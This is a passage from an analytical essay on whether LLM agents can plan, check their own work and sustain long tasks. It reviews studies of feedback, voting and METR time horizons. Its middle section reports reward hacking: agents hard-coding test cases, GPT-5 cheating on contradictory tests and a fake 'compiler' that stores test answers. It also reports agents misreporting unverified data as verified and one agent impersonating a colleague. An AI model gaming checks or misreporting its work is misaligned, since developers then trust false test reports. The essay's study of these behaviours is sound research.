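Some recent papers test older models. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which they chose because these have no reasoning training. Their best set-up solved 78% of solvable tasks when it had to write the whole plan in advance, and their systems recognised fewer than 10% of unsolvable ones. These results show how much prompting can do for such models, but the researchers warn that models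 trained for long reasoning may behave differently.

### Can a model now check its own work?

GPT-4 judged its own answers poorly when Kambhampati's group had it check them in a separate prompt. A reasoning model can check its work in the intermediate text, before it commits to an answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that o1-mini solved 96% of 220 graph-colouring problems from those experiments without any outside checker, whereas GPT-4 had solved 16%. Whatever o1-mini did in its hidden text worked far better than GPT-4's self-criticism.

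This doesn't prove that o1-mini checked anything, because it may just have guessed better. R1's reasoning text is public, and in one renamed Blocksworld problem it goes through the plan and lists the preconditions of each step before answering. Kambhampati and colleagues warn against taking such passages literally. A model trained on a lot of human scratch work can imitate a check without the result affecting its answer.

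Shojaee and colleagues checked the intermediate solutions that reasoning models wrote before their final answers against the rules of each puzzle. On easy puzzles, the models often found a right answer early and then wasted effort on wrong alternatives. When they failed, they often settled on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of their text on it. A model that checked its work well would have stopped once it had a right answer and started again after a wrong one.

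Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because a proof can fail at any step and proofs in ordinary language have no automatic checker like VAL. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie the same distance apart. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the proof-checking language Lean had verified the model's results along the way, Bubeck dismissed the idea, saying that the model reasons like a person and people don't use Lean when they reason.

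If his account is right, the model kept a long argument correct with no outside signal, which the experiments with GPT-4 gave little reason to expect. But we can't infer from one success how often the same model presents a faulty proof with equal confidence, and that rate matters more than its best result to anyone who relies on the model alone.

The training loop has difficulty with such proofs too, because it needs a program to mark the answers. Developers can instead train a second model to judge them. Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* how developers have people rank a model's solutions, train a "reward model" on the rankings, and use it to score new solutions automatically. This extends the training to problems that no program can check, but a judge trained on people's preferences can share people's mistakes, so its verdicts are less dependable than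 VAL's.

### What are the models doing?

Kambhampati still calls the process approximate retrieval. He told Quanta Magazine that it lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the intermediate text to words people mumble to jog their memory, where the exact words barely matter if they bring up something useful.

He and his colleagues suggest a way to put this formally. Let T be the text of a task and A some additional text. For a given task there may be an A such that

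Pr(the model solves T, given T + A) > Pr(the model solves T, given T alone).

On this account, training teaches the model to write a suitable A for each task. The formula doesn't require A to be a sensible explanation, or even to be in a human language.

Several experiments fit this idea. In 2025, Kambhampati's group replaced the correct intermediate text for a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance didn't suffer. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that a string of dots could work in place of written steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley reported in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for mathematics questions had minimal influence on the answers. An earlier version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese, and its accuracy fell when the company retrained it to write readable text.

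These findings concern the connection between the text and the answer, and they are good reasons not to believe an answer just because the explanation looks convincing. Kambhampati and colleagues found that seeing the intermediate text made people who couldn't check the solutions themselves more likely to accept wrong answers. But the findings don't show that the answers are usually wrong or that the text is useless. Kempt and Lavie point out that in the experiment with dots, the model needed either the dots or the written steps to do the task. The dots gave it more computation, even though they carried no meaning.

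Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a position between the two. She told the magazine that the method works, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed. Her group found that reasoning models solved visual puzzles partly through surface-level shortcuts. She compares the models with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody knows how it reaches its predictions. She still wants the models to be right for the right reasons, because people need to trust them in areas where they can't check the answers.

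Bubeck would rather discuss what the models can do than how they do it. He also says that anyone can read the reasoning behind the unit distance proof, but OpenAI published a summary that two experts rewrote with help from another OpenAI model. Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't determine from the summary what the model was doing.

Kempt and Lavie, a philosopher and a computer scientist, think the debate over what counts as real reasoning starts from too narrow a definition. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacities. People often do this without grasping the principles, as when children learn by copying others or adults rely on rules of thumb. Reasoning models imitate people thinking out loud, use what they have written so far, and sometimes correct it. Because this can produce answers nobody gave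 them, Kempt and Lavie conclude that the imitation is itself a kind of reasoning.

This conclusion follows largely from how reasoning is defined, so a reader who thinks that reasoning requires understanding will reject the argument's first step. Kempt and Lavie concede that the models lack common sense and any grounding in experience, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. But a definition based on behaviour is the useful one for judging what a system might do. Kempt and Lavie add that the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots" may lead people to underestimate both the models' abilities and the risks, and may weaken support for regulation.

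### What follows for the low-risk argument

Kambhampati, Bubeck and Mitchell agree that reasoning models produce many correct answers but disagree about the process behind them. Whoever is right, the low-risk argument has a false premise. If the models still work by approximate retrieval, then retrieval doesn't prevent planning, because these models can write valid plans of several hundred steps, even with names they have never seen. If they work some other way, the argument is wrong to assume approximate retrieval.

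A defender could save the second premise by defining "reliably" more strictly. No reasoning model comes with a guarantee, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems with ordinary names. But that is Kambhampati's standard for deciding whether to trust a system, which is a different question from whether to fear it. A model with that record shouldn't plan a space mission without a checker, though it could be good enough for an attacker who has several chances.

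So "approximate retrieval" can remain a fair description of how a model works even after the model overcomes the inability to plan once associated with it. Anyone who argues that weak planning means low risk has to show that a particular model, with the tools it will actually have, fails at the kind of planning a particular harm requires, and has to repeat the test for each new model. Kambhampati's group concludes, more modestly, that reasoning models are better guessers but still need external verifiers.

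## Do tools and feedback from the environment give agents the checks they lack?

A reasoning model no longer has its checker after training, but an agent usually works where its mistakes have visible results. If it writes a broken program, the computer returns an error message, and if it enters a wrong password, the website rejects it. Such feedback might help an agent correct its mistakes, as feedback from the plan checker VAL helped GPT-4 correct its plans in Blocksworld. Whether it does depends on how good the feedback is and whether the agent uses it.

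### Repairing a calendar

Suppose a calendar program has a function that returns the number of days in February. It returns 29 for every year divisible by 4, and a user complains that the program treats 2100 as a leap year. A coding agent receives the complaint, a copy of the program and permission to run commands.

1. The agent searches the files for "February" and opens the one that contains the function.
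2. It changes the rule so that multiples of 100 get 28 days, but leaves out a bracket.
3. It runs the program's tests. The program doesn't start, and the error message names the line with the missing bracket, which the agent adds.
4. It runs the tests again. The one for 2100 passes, but the one for 2000 fails with the message "expected 29, got 28".
5. It adds an exception for multiples of 400. All the tests pass, and the agent reports that it has repaired the bug.

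Coding agents repeat this cycle many times. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents repairing software and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task.

The search in step 1 gives the agent information but doesn't check its work. The error message and the tests act as verifiers, because each can reject the program. The error message rejects only programs that can't run, while the tests reject programs that give a wrong answer for any tested year. Without a test for 2000, the agent would have stopped at step 4 with a program that got that year wrong.

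### How good is the feedback?

Feedback, like any verifier, should be sound. It should also cover as much as possible of what the user wants. Speed and cost limit how many attempts the agent can make, and if it can't undo an action, it may get only one attempt.

A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run, and a unit test runs one piece of code and compares the result with the expected one.

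| Feedback | What acceptance guarantees | How much of the request it covers | Speed and cost | Can the agent undo the attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The program is well formed | Very little | Usually seconds, nearly free | Yes |
| Unit tests | Right results in the tested cases | Whatever the programmers thought to test | Seconds to hours | Yes, in a copy of the program |
| Proof checker | The proof is valid | Everything in the formal statement | Usually quick, but proofs are expensive to write | Yes |
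| Simulator | The plan works in the simulated world | Whatever the simulator includes | Seconds to days | Yes, by resetting it |
| Web page | Nothing, since the page may be wrong | Almost any topic, unevenly | Seconds | Reading changes nothing, but submitting a form may be final |
| Human reply | Nothing certain, since people make mistakes | Potentially everything, including what the user meant | Minutes to days, and expensive | Not once someone has read the message |

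Compilers and tests give definite results on narrow questions, but for broader questions agents depend on web pages and people, whose answers are uncertain. Proof checkers come closest to giving definite results on a broad range of questions, but only for requests that somebody has turned into mathematics.

An agent gets especially poor feedback when a person doesn't reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. It spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point wouldn't have changed the account's name back. In some current systems, restoring an agent this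 way can make it send the same payment twice.

### Taking the feedback away

Two designs from 2023 suggested that outside feedback might help agents correct their mistakes. In Reflexion, an agent that had failed a task wrote a note about what went wrong and read it before trying again. In CRITIC, a model checked its draft answer with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and then revised it. Most of CRITIC's gain disappeared when the model had to criticise its own answers without the tools. Reflexion's results are harder to interpret because some tests used the answer key to tell the agent that it had failed, a practice that Huang and colleagues later criticised.

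Self-criticism can sometimes help, though. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 15 competition mathematics problems 200 times each and judge every answer 50 times. With a single attempt at each problem, the model solved one. Taking its most common answer solved four, and taking the answer it scored highest solved eight, with no outside signal about which answers were right. This took 10,000 judgements per problem, and 15 problems are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also found that models were "remarkably weak" at checking when simply asked to check. Models did better when shown rival answers, because the differences between them pointed to likely mistakes.

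The most direct way to test whether feedback helps coding agents is to stop them from running code. Lin and colleagues gave three agents the same 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. In one version, the agents could run code freely. In another, their instructions forbade running tests, and the software the tests needed was missing. The researchers then checked every repair with a separate set of official tests.

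| Agent | Model | Repaired without running tests | Repaired with free use of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 147 | 148 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 | 131 |
| OpenCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 | 20 |

Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests anyway, so the researchers blocked the commands in a further run on 100 of the bugs. Claude Code then repaired 63 of them, compared with 67 when it could run anything. Without running tests, it also used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time.

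These results count somewhat against the view that agents work only because the environment corrects them. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are also consistent with a real benefit of a few percentage points. The bugs are public, so the models may have memorized some of the repairs. OpenCode's model finished training before half of the bugs were released, but it repaired too few for us to conclude much from its results.

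There was often little for feedback to correct. The two commercial agents usually found the right file just by reading, and in 54% to 66% of cases they changed the code only once. Feedback also missed most of their remaining mistakes, since 81% to 100% of their failed repairs had passed the tests they chose to run. Training may also explain part of the result, because if developers had already trained the models against tests, the models would have gained much of the benefit of feedback before the experiment.

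Other experiments also found modest gains. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, let models submit a repair up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. The average success rate on SWE-bench rose from 80% to 83%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had agents add one feature after another to a program, building either on agents' earlier work or on people's. When the agents could see the tests for the features already in place, results rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5. The tests also revealed names and conventions that the next feature relied on, so they worked partly as hints. Seeing the tests didn't change the difference between building on agents' code and on people's.

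Feedback can make things worse when the agent handles it badly. In *AgentModernize* (2026), agents rewrote old business software, and a validator sent back corrections. Their average score over eight cases was 23.8% without the corrections and 23.0% with them. The corrections raised the scores in three cases from zero, one of them to 53%. In another case, the corrections introduced new faults, and the score fell from 76% to 12%.

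An agent may also ignore available evidence. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents do use such evidence. A language model also analyzed the runs, and its readings weren't checked against those of humans. It estimated that tests would have caught the original mistake in 21% of the runs, rechecking the environment in 43%, and an independent judge who read the neglected evidence in 74%.

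A small amount of outside feedback during training can have a large effect. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model that can answer with or without written reasoning. Without written reasoning, the model solved 1 of 80 Blocksworld problems in which the blocks had moved unexpectedly. Salas let the model reason about other problems, kept 24 plans that passed the plan validator VAL, and trained the model on them. It then solved 57 of the 80 without written reasoning. Eight repetitions of the training gave scores between 45 and 70.

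Salas also tested whether VAL chose better training examples than the model did. In one comparison, the model produced 102 correct plans out of 160 after training on VAL's choices and 69 after training on its own. The advantage was not reliable across eight further training runs. But the two methods could differ on only 11 of the 24 examples, because the other 13 problems had a single candidate plan each. The list of problems also came from VAL and included only those with at least one valid plan. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how a model would do with no verifier at all.

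### What a weak check lets through

Most feedback is less dependable than VAL, so it matters how many wrong answers get past it. Let p be the share of proposals that are right and f the share of wrong proposals that the check accepts. If the check accepts every right proposal, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 30% of proposals are right, then out of 1,000 proposals the check accepts 300 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted answers are right. If only 1% of proposals are right, as in the earlier example of a fallible verifier, about 17% of the answers accepted by the same check are right.

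The table shows the share of accepted answers that are right for checks of different quality.

| Proposals that are right | Check accepts 1% of wrong answers | Check accepts 5% | Check accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 35% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 12% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.1% |

A set of tests can therefore be good enough for routine repairs and nearly useless for hard ones. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the tests that agents chose for themselves were about as weak as those in the last column. Claude Code repaired roughly 65% of the bugs. If all its correct repairs and 81% of its faulty ones passed its own tests, a pass raised the chance that a repair was correct only from 65% to 70%.

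An agent that retries until a check accepts its answer can still end up with a wrong one. If 1% of its proposals are right, and the check accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, about 6 proposals in 100 will pass. The agent will stop after about 17 attempts on average, usually with a wrong answer, though it would need about 100 to produce a right one.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If each check accepts 5% of wrong answers, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 17% to 80%. A second check that accepts the same wrong answers as the first adds nothing. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a verifier that shared the agent's information added little.

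Comparing answers can also work better than accepting or rejecting each one separately. On one of the problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 200 times, it gave the right answer once and the same wrong answer 124 times. It scored the right answer at 98% and no wrong answer above 76%, so Zhao and colleagues could find the right answer by picking the highest score. Accepting every answer that scored above 50% would also have let through two wrong answers, which the model had given 25 times in total.

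### Passing the test without doing the task

The calculation assumes that wrong answers pass a check only by luck. But an agent can also write code to fit the check, which researchers call reward hacking. In the calendar example, the agent could leave the faulty rule alone and add a line that returns 28 for the year 2100. Every test would pass, but the code would still be wrong for 2200.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often models cheat by giving them tests that contradicted the instructions, as a calendar test would if it required February 2100 to have 30 days. The prompt told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible repairs to large programs, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming puzzles.

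On another set of puzzles, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. Similar wording helped much less on large programs. Letting the model end the task and ask for a person helped more there, cutting GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models also did worse on ordinary repairs.

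Repeated feedback raised honest success from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating from 33% to 38%. A model that can see which test it failed can use that information to fix the program or to get around the test.

Cheating of this kind is harder to measure when the task is possible, because the agent may have passed honestly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. Agents could see tests of single features, such as sorting or filtering in a database, while hidden tests combined the features. All the models scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. Giving the agents more rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap.

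The AI company Weco, which ran the study, counts the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since a program whose features work separately but fail together may just have bugs. Other cases are clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests in a table. In both cases, the developer sees a perfect test report.

Disabling part of a program can show whether a test result depends on it. *Building to the Test* (2026) examined software components that agents had delivered with a demonstration page. The researchers disabled a function in the component and reran the page's tests. In one case, 12 of 29 tests then failed, which showed that the page used the component. If all the tests had still passed, the agent would have built the feature into the page instead of the component.

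Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that models learn such shortcuts in training, when they can get at the answer and are rewarded only for passing. Gui gave models new problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. If this is typical, agents are most likely to look for shortcuts on the tasks where a weak check already lets through the most wrong answers.

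These rates are uncertain because methods for measuring cheating are still immature. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that researchers often rely on another language model to read an agent's reasoning afterwards and judge whether it cheated.

### Research without a test suite

Agents can fail for a different reason when no program can grade their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for data in tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with a $3,000 budget for using the model, rented processors and full access to the web. The researchers who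 wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and repaired it. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't get past. People stepped in only to patch the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

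Even so, the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the agents for choosing data and experiments without good reason and for drawing conclusions that the evidence didn't support. After a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model, one agent concluded that no such signal existed. The other had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

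The agents had a checker, another copy of the model, which reviewed each draft against the conference's criteria and didn't recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, though mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but didn't change their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

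The lack of a verdict therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the calendar example, the agent can see the year and the expected answer in a failed test, and it can try again within seconds. It can't learn what to study instead from a reviewer's complaint that the data look hand-picked, and testing a new idea may take hours. One agent's last experiment ran for nine hours, and only 16 experiments of that length, run one after another, fit into six days. An agent whose tests take a minute could run over 8,000 in the same time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 16 attempts will usually all fail, while 8,000 are almost certain to include a success.

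The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them less open to a different approach. But the faults were serious, and a further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them.

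### Who writes the check?

Kambhampati accepts that feedback can supply much of what a model lacks. He told Quanta Magazine that the best reasoning models work partly because ordinary software often guides them and verifies their outputs, as it does in coding agents. As with LLM-Modulo, the whole system then deserves the credit for an agent's success.

The opposing view is that feedback only moves the problem to whoever writes the check. Salas notes that a verifier can't establish that its rules are complete, as the glued block illustrated earlier. In the calendar example, the person who decided to test the year 2000 supplied the knowledge that caught the mistake.

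Agents could take over this work too, but they aren't yet good at it. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs that detect security flaws in other programs without running them. Each agent received a flawed version and a repaired version of a real program, and had 50 minutes. On average, 78% of the detectors could run, and 74% reported something in the flawed version that they no longer reported in the repaired one. Only 32%, fewer than half of those, passed every requirement, which included avoiding false alarms and not hard-coding the example. Another language model judged some of the requirements, so a few of the failures may be debatable.

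Each position fits some tasks better than others. Software is unusual because programmers have spent decades writing compilers and tests, which an agent can use with little extra work. The checks are fast, they run on a disposable copy, and failures are usually reproducible. Even here, the checks cover only what someone thought to include, which is why the gap between results on visible and hidden tests grows with the size of the program.

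In other fields, the outcome may arrive late or have several possible causes. A shop whose sales fall after it raises prices can't repeat the month at the old prices to find out whether the increase was the cause. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment prevented a disease, and will rarely know what would have happened to that patient without it. An agent can't use such feedback to make hundreds of quick corrections. This could change in some fields. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers rejected these two papers, but reviewers that reject everything would have done the same, so they can't say whether theirs are good enough.

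The low-risk argument is therefore weakest for tasks that give an agent quick and clear feedback, and some of these tasks are harmful. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need a test suite to know that it has succeeded, because gaining access is both the goal and the feedback. However, it has no safe copy to practise on unless it can build one.

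## Do small errors still make long autonomous tasks fail?

Quick feedback lets an agent repair some of its mistakes, but a long task gives it more chances to make them. In talks he gave in 2023, LeCun built a general argument against language models on this point. Each token that a model writes has some probability e of taking the text off the path to a correct answer. If e stays the same throughout and nothing brings the text back, an answer of n tokens is still correct with probability

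(1 − e)ⁿ

which falls exponentially as n grows. The formula works equally well for an agent's steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, and about 1 chance in 23,000 of finishing 1,000.

Early tests of agents seemed to fit the idea that small errors make long tasks fail. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, observes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

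The arithmetic is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions that no mistake is recoverable and that mistakes are independent. Independence means that an agent that has made no mistakes so far is as likely as any other to make one on the next step. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage. If it never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but its mistakes cluster in certain tasks.

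| Assumption | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, no repairs | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% error rate, nine in ten repaired | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| No errors on half the tasks, 2% on the rest | 91% | 57% | 50% |

With repairs, the agent's chance of success still falls as the task gets longer, but the agent can go ten times as far before it falls to the same level. Clustering of mistakes has a larger effect, because success on very long tasks then depends almost entirely on which kind of task the agent gets.

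Agents do fail to repair mistakes. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through, and its effects appeared much later. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. In 56 of the 95 runs, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a restart. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover. Some of the failures had little to do with the model's reasoning. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

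### A proof that agents must fail?

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that some tasks are too complex for a language model to carry out or check, however rarely it makes mistakes. This is a stronger claim than LeCun's. In January 2026 the press covered the paper as a mathematical case against AI agents.

Sikka and Sikka start from the amount of computation in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer compares every token in its input with every other. For N tokens, each represented by d numbers, this takes about N² × d operations, whatever the text is about. When they gave a small Llama model any input of 17 tokens, it always performed about 109 billion operations. But some tasks need more operations than that. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that there are always problems a computer can solve with more time but not with less.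 Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of size n that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

They apply the same argument to checking an agent's work. Suppose one agent claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. A second agent that checks the claim by comparing the route with every alternative would have to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, far more than its computation allows.

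A fixed amount of computation certainly can't do a job that needs more, but this is true of any computer, and the theorem covers less than it seems to:

- **Small tasks fall outside it.** Since n is smaller than N, n³ can exceed N² × d only if n is larger than d, which is in the thousands for current models. By this count, a cubic task with 500 items is well within the budget. Tasks whose cost grows exponentially exceed it much sooner.
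- **"Hallucinate" includes right answers.** Sikka and Sikka count an answer as a hallucination even if it happens to be correct, as long as the model didn't carry out the computation. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how often the answers will be wrong.
- **The budget is for one pass through the model.** As with Kambhampati's argument from constant time per token, the total grows when the model writes more.
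- **The proof leaves out tools.** The theorem mentions agents, but the proof counts only the model's own operations.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they offer this as an intuition that they plan to analyse later. They argue that each step still has the same bounded computation, and that the models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. The bound on each step is a weak objection, because every long computation consists of small steps. But token limits do constrain tasks such as a tall Tower of Hanoi, where even the answer is very long.

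A model that answers without written reasoning comes closest to what the proof describes, but even such a model isn't that limited. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's flagship model this way and estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test.

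Tools matter most for agents. Dynamic programming finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 400 million operations, which take an ordinary laptop seconds. An agent can write the short program, run it and compare the result with the claimed route. Sikka and Sikka rule out such shortcuts in their example, but they accept that people are reducing the limits with composite systems and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". Their advice to take extreme care is sensible for a bare model, but they haven't shown that an agent with a computer must fail.

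### A million steps without a mistake

Repeated calls to a model can also avoid the failure that LeCun's formula predicts. *The Illusion of Thinking* found that models' accuracy collapsed on tall Towers of Hanoi when they had to write out the whole solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked for the moves separately, collected at least three responses for each one, discarded suspect responses and chose the move by a vote among the rest.

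The simplest version of the voting rule accepts the first answer to receive three votes. If each response is wrong with a small probability e, independently of the others, a wrong answer wins with a probability of at most about 10e³. With e = 0.1%, a system that asked the model once per move would make about 1,000 mistakes on the whole puzzle, while one that used voting would have about a 99% chance of making none. With e = 1%, voting would still leave about ten mistakes, so the model must already be good at single steps.

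Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes every time. A few moves in the experiment needed notably more rounds of voting than the others, which the researchers recognised as a possible concern. Voting also requires answers that can be compared, which is easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where two correct moves are identical, but harder in programming, where two correct repairs may have almost no lines in common.

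The biggest restriction is that the task must divide cleanly into separate parts. A simple rule gives the position of the discs after any number of moves, so a thousand workers could each take a stretch of the puzzle. METR wouldn't call this a long task, because it counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By its definition, a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. The million-step result therefore shows that errors need not accumulate over many steps, but it gives little evidence about work that nobody knows how to divide.

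### Measuring longer tasks

METR measures how agents do on less tidy work with its time horizons. Its method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt well-specified tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes an average of the successful attempts as the task's length, and it relies on estimates for the rest.
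2. An agent tries each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent worked alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

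Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate explained METR's early data well. On this model, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, with each minute of human work as a step.

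Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a horizon of 59 minutes, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute. A 12-hour horizon corresponds to about 0.1% per minute. LeCun's formula can therefore be roughly right about agents even if his pessimism is wrong, because further training has kept lowering the error rate e.

### Do failures become rarer as a task goes on?

Ord later abandoned the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate declined as a task went on. If this is right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life predicts, and worse on short ones. People's failure rates seemed to decline even faster.

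Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that time horizons can't show this. In the example of clustered mistakes, the agent's error rate stays constant within each task, but the average rate falls as tasks get longer because the agent fails early on difficult tasks and only the easy ones are left. Differences between tasks may therefore produce a declining curve even if the agent doesn't improve during any of them.

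Running the same task twice helps separate the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice in a row as it is to complete a single two-hour task. If failures become rarer as a task goes on, two successes in a row should be less likely than completing the two-hour task. Zhao found no model in METR's data that clearly showed this pattern. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that failure rates rise during a task. In the newer data, this result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's conclusions also assume that repeated runs are independent, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued, which METR's data can't confirm.

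According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips can explain the mixed results. On the tasks where it always failed, GPT-5 probably lacked something that more attempts wouldn't supply.

### Half the time and four times out of five

An agent that fails half the time isn't much use without supervision, so METR also reports the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both values for recent models from METR's data, and Ord gives them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column shows the 80% horizon that a constant failure rate would predict, which is 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

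| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

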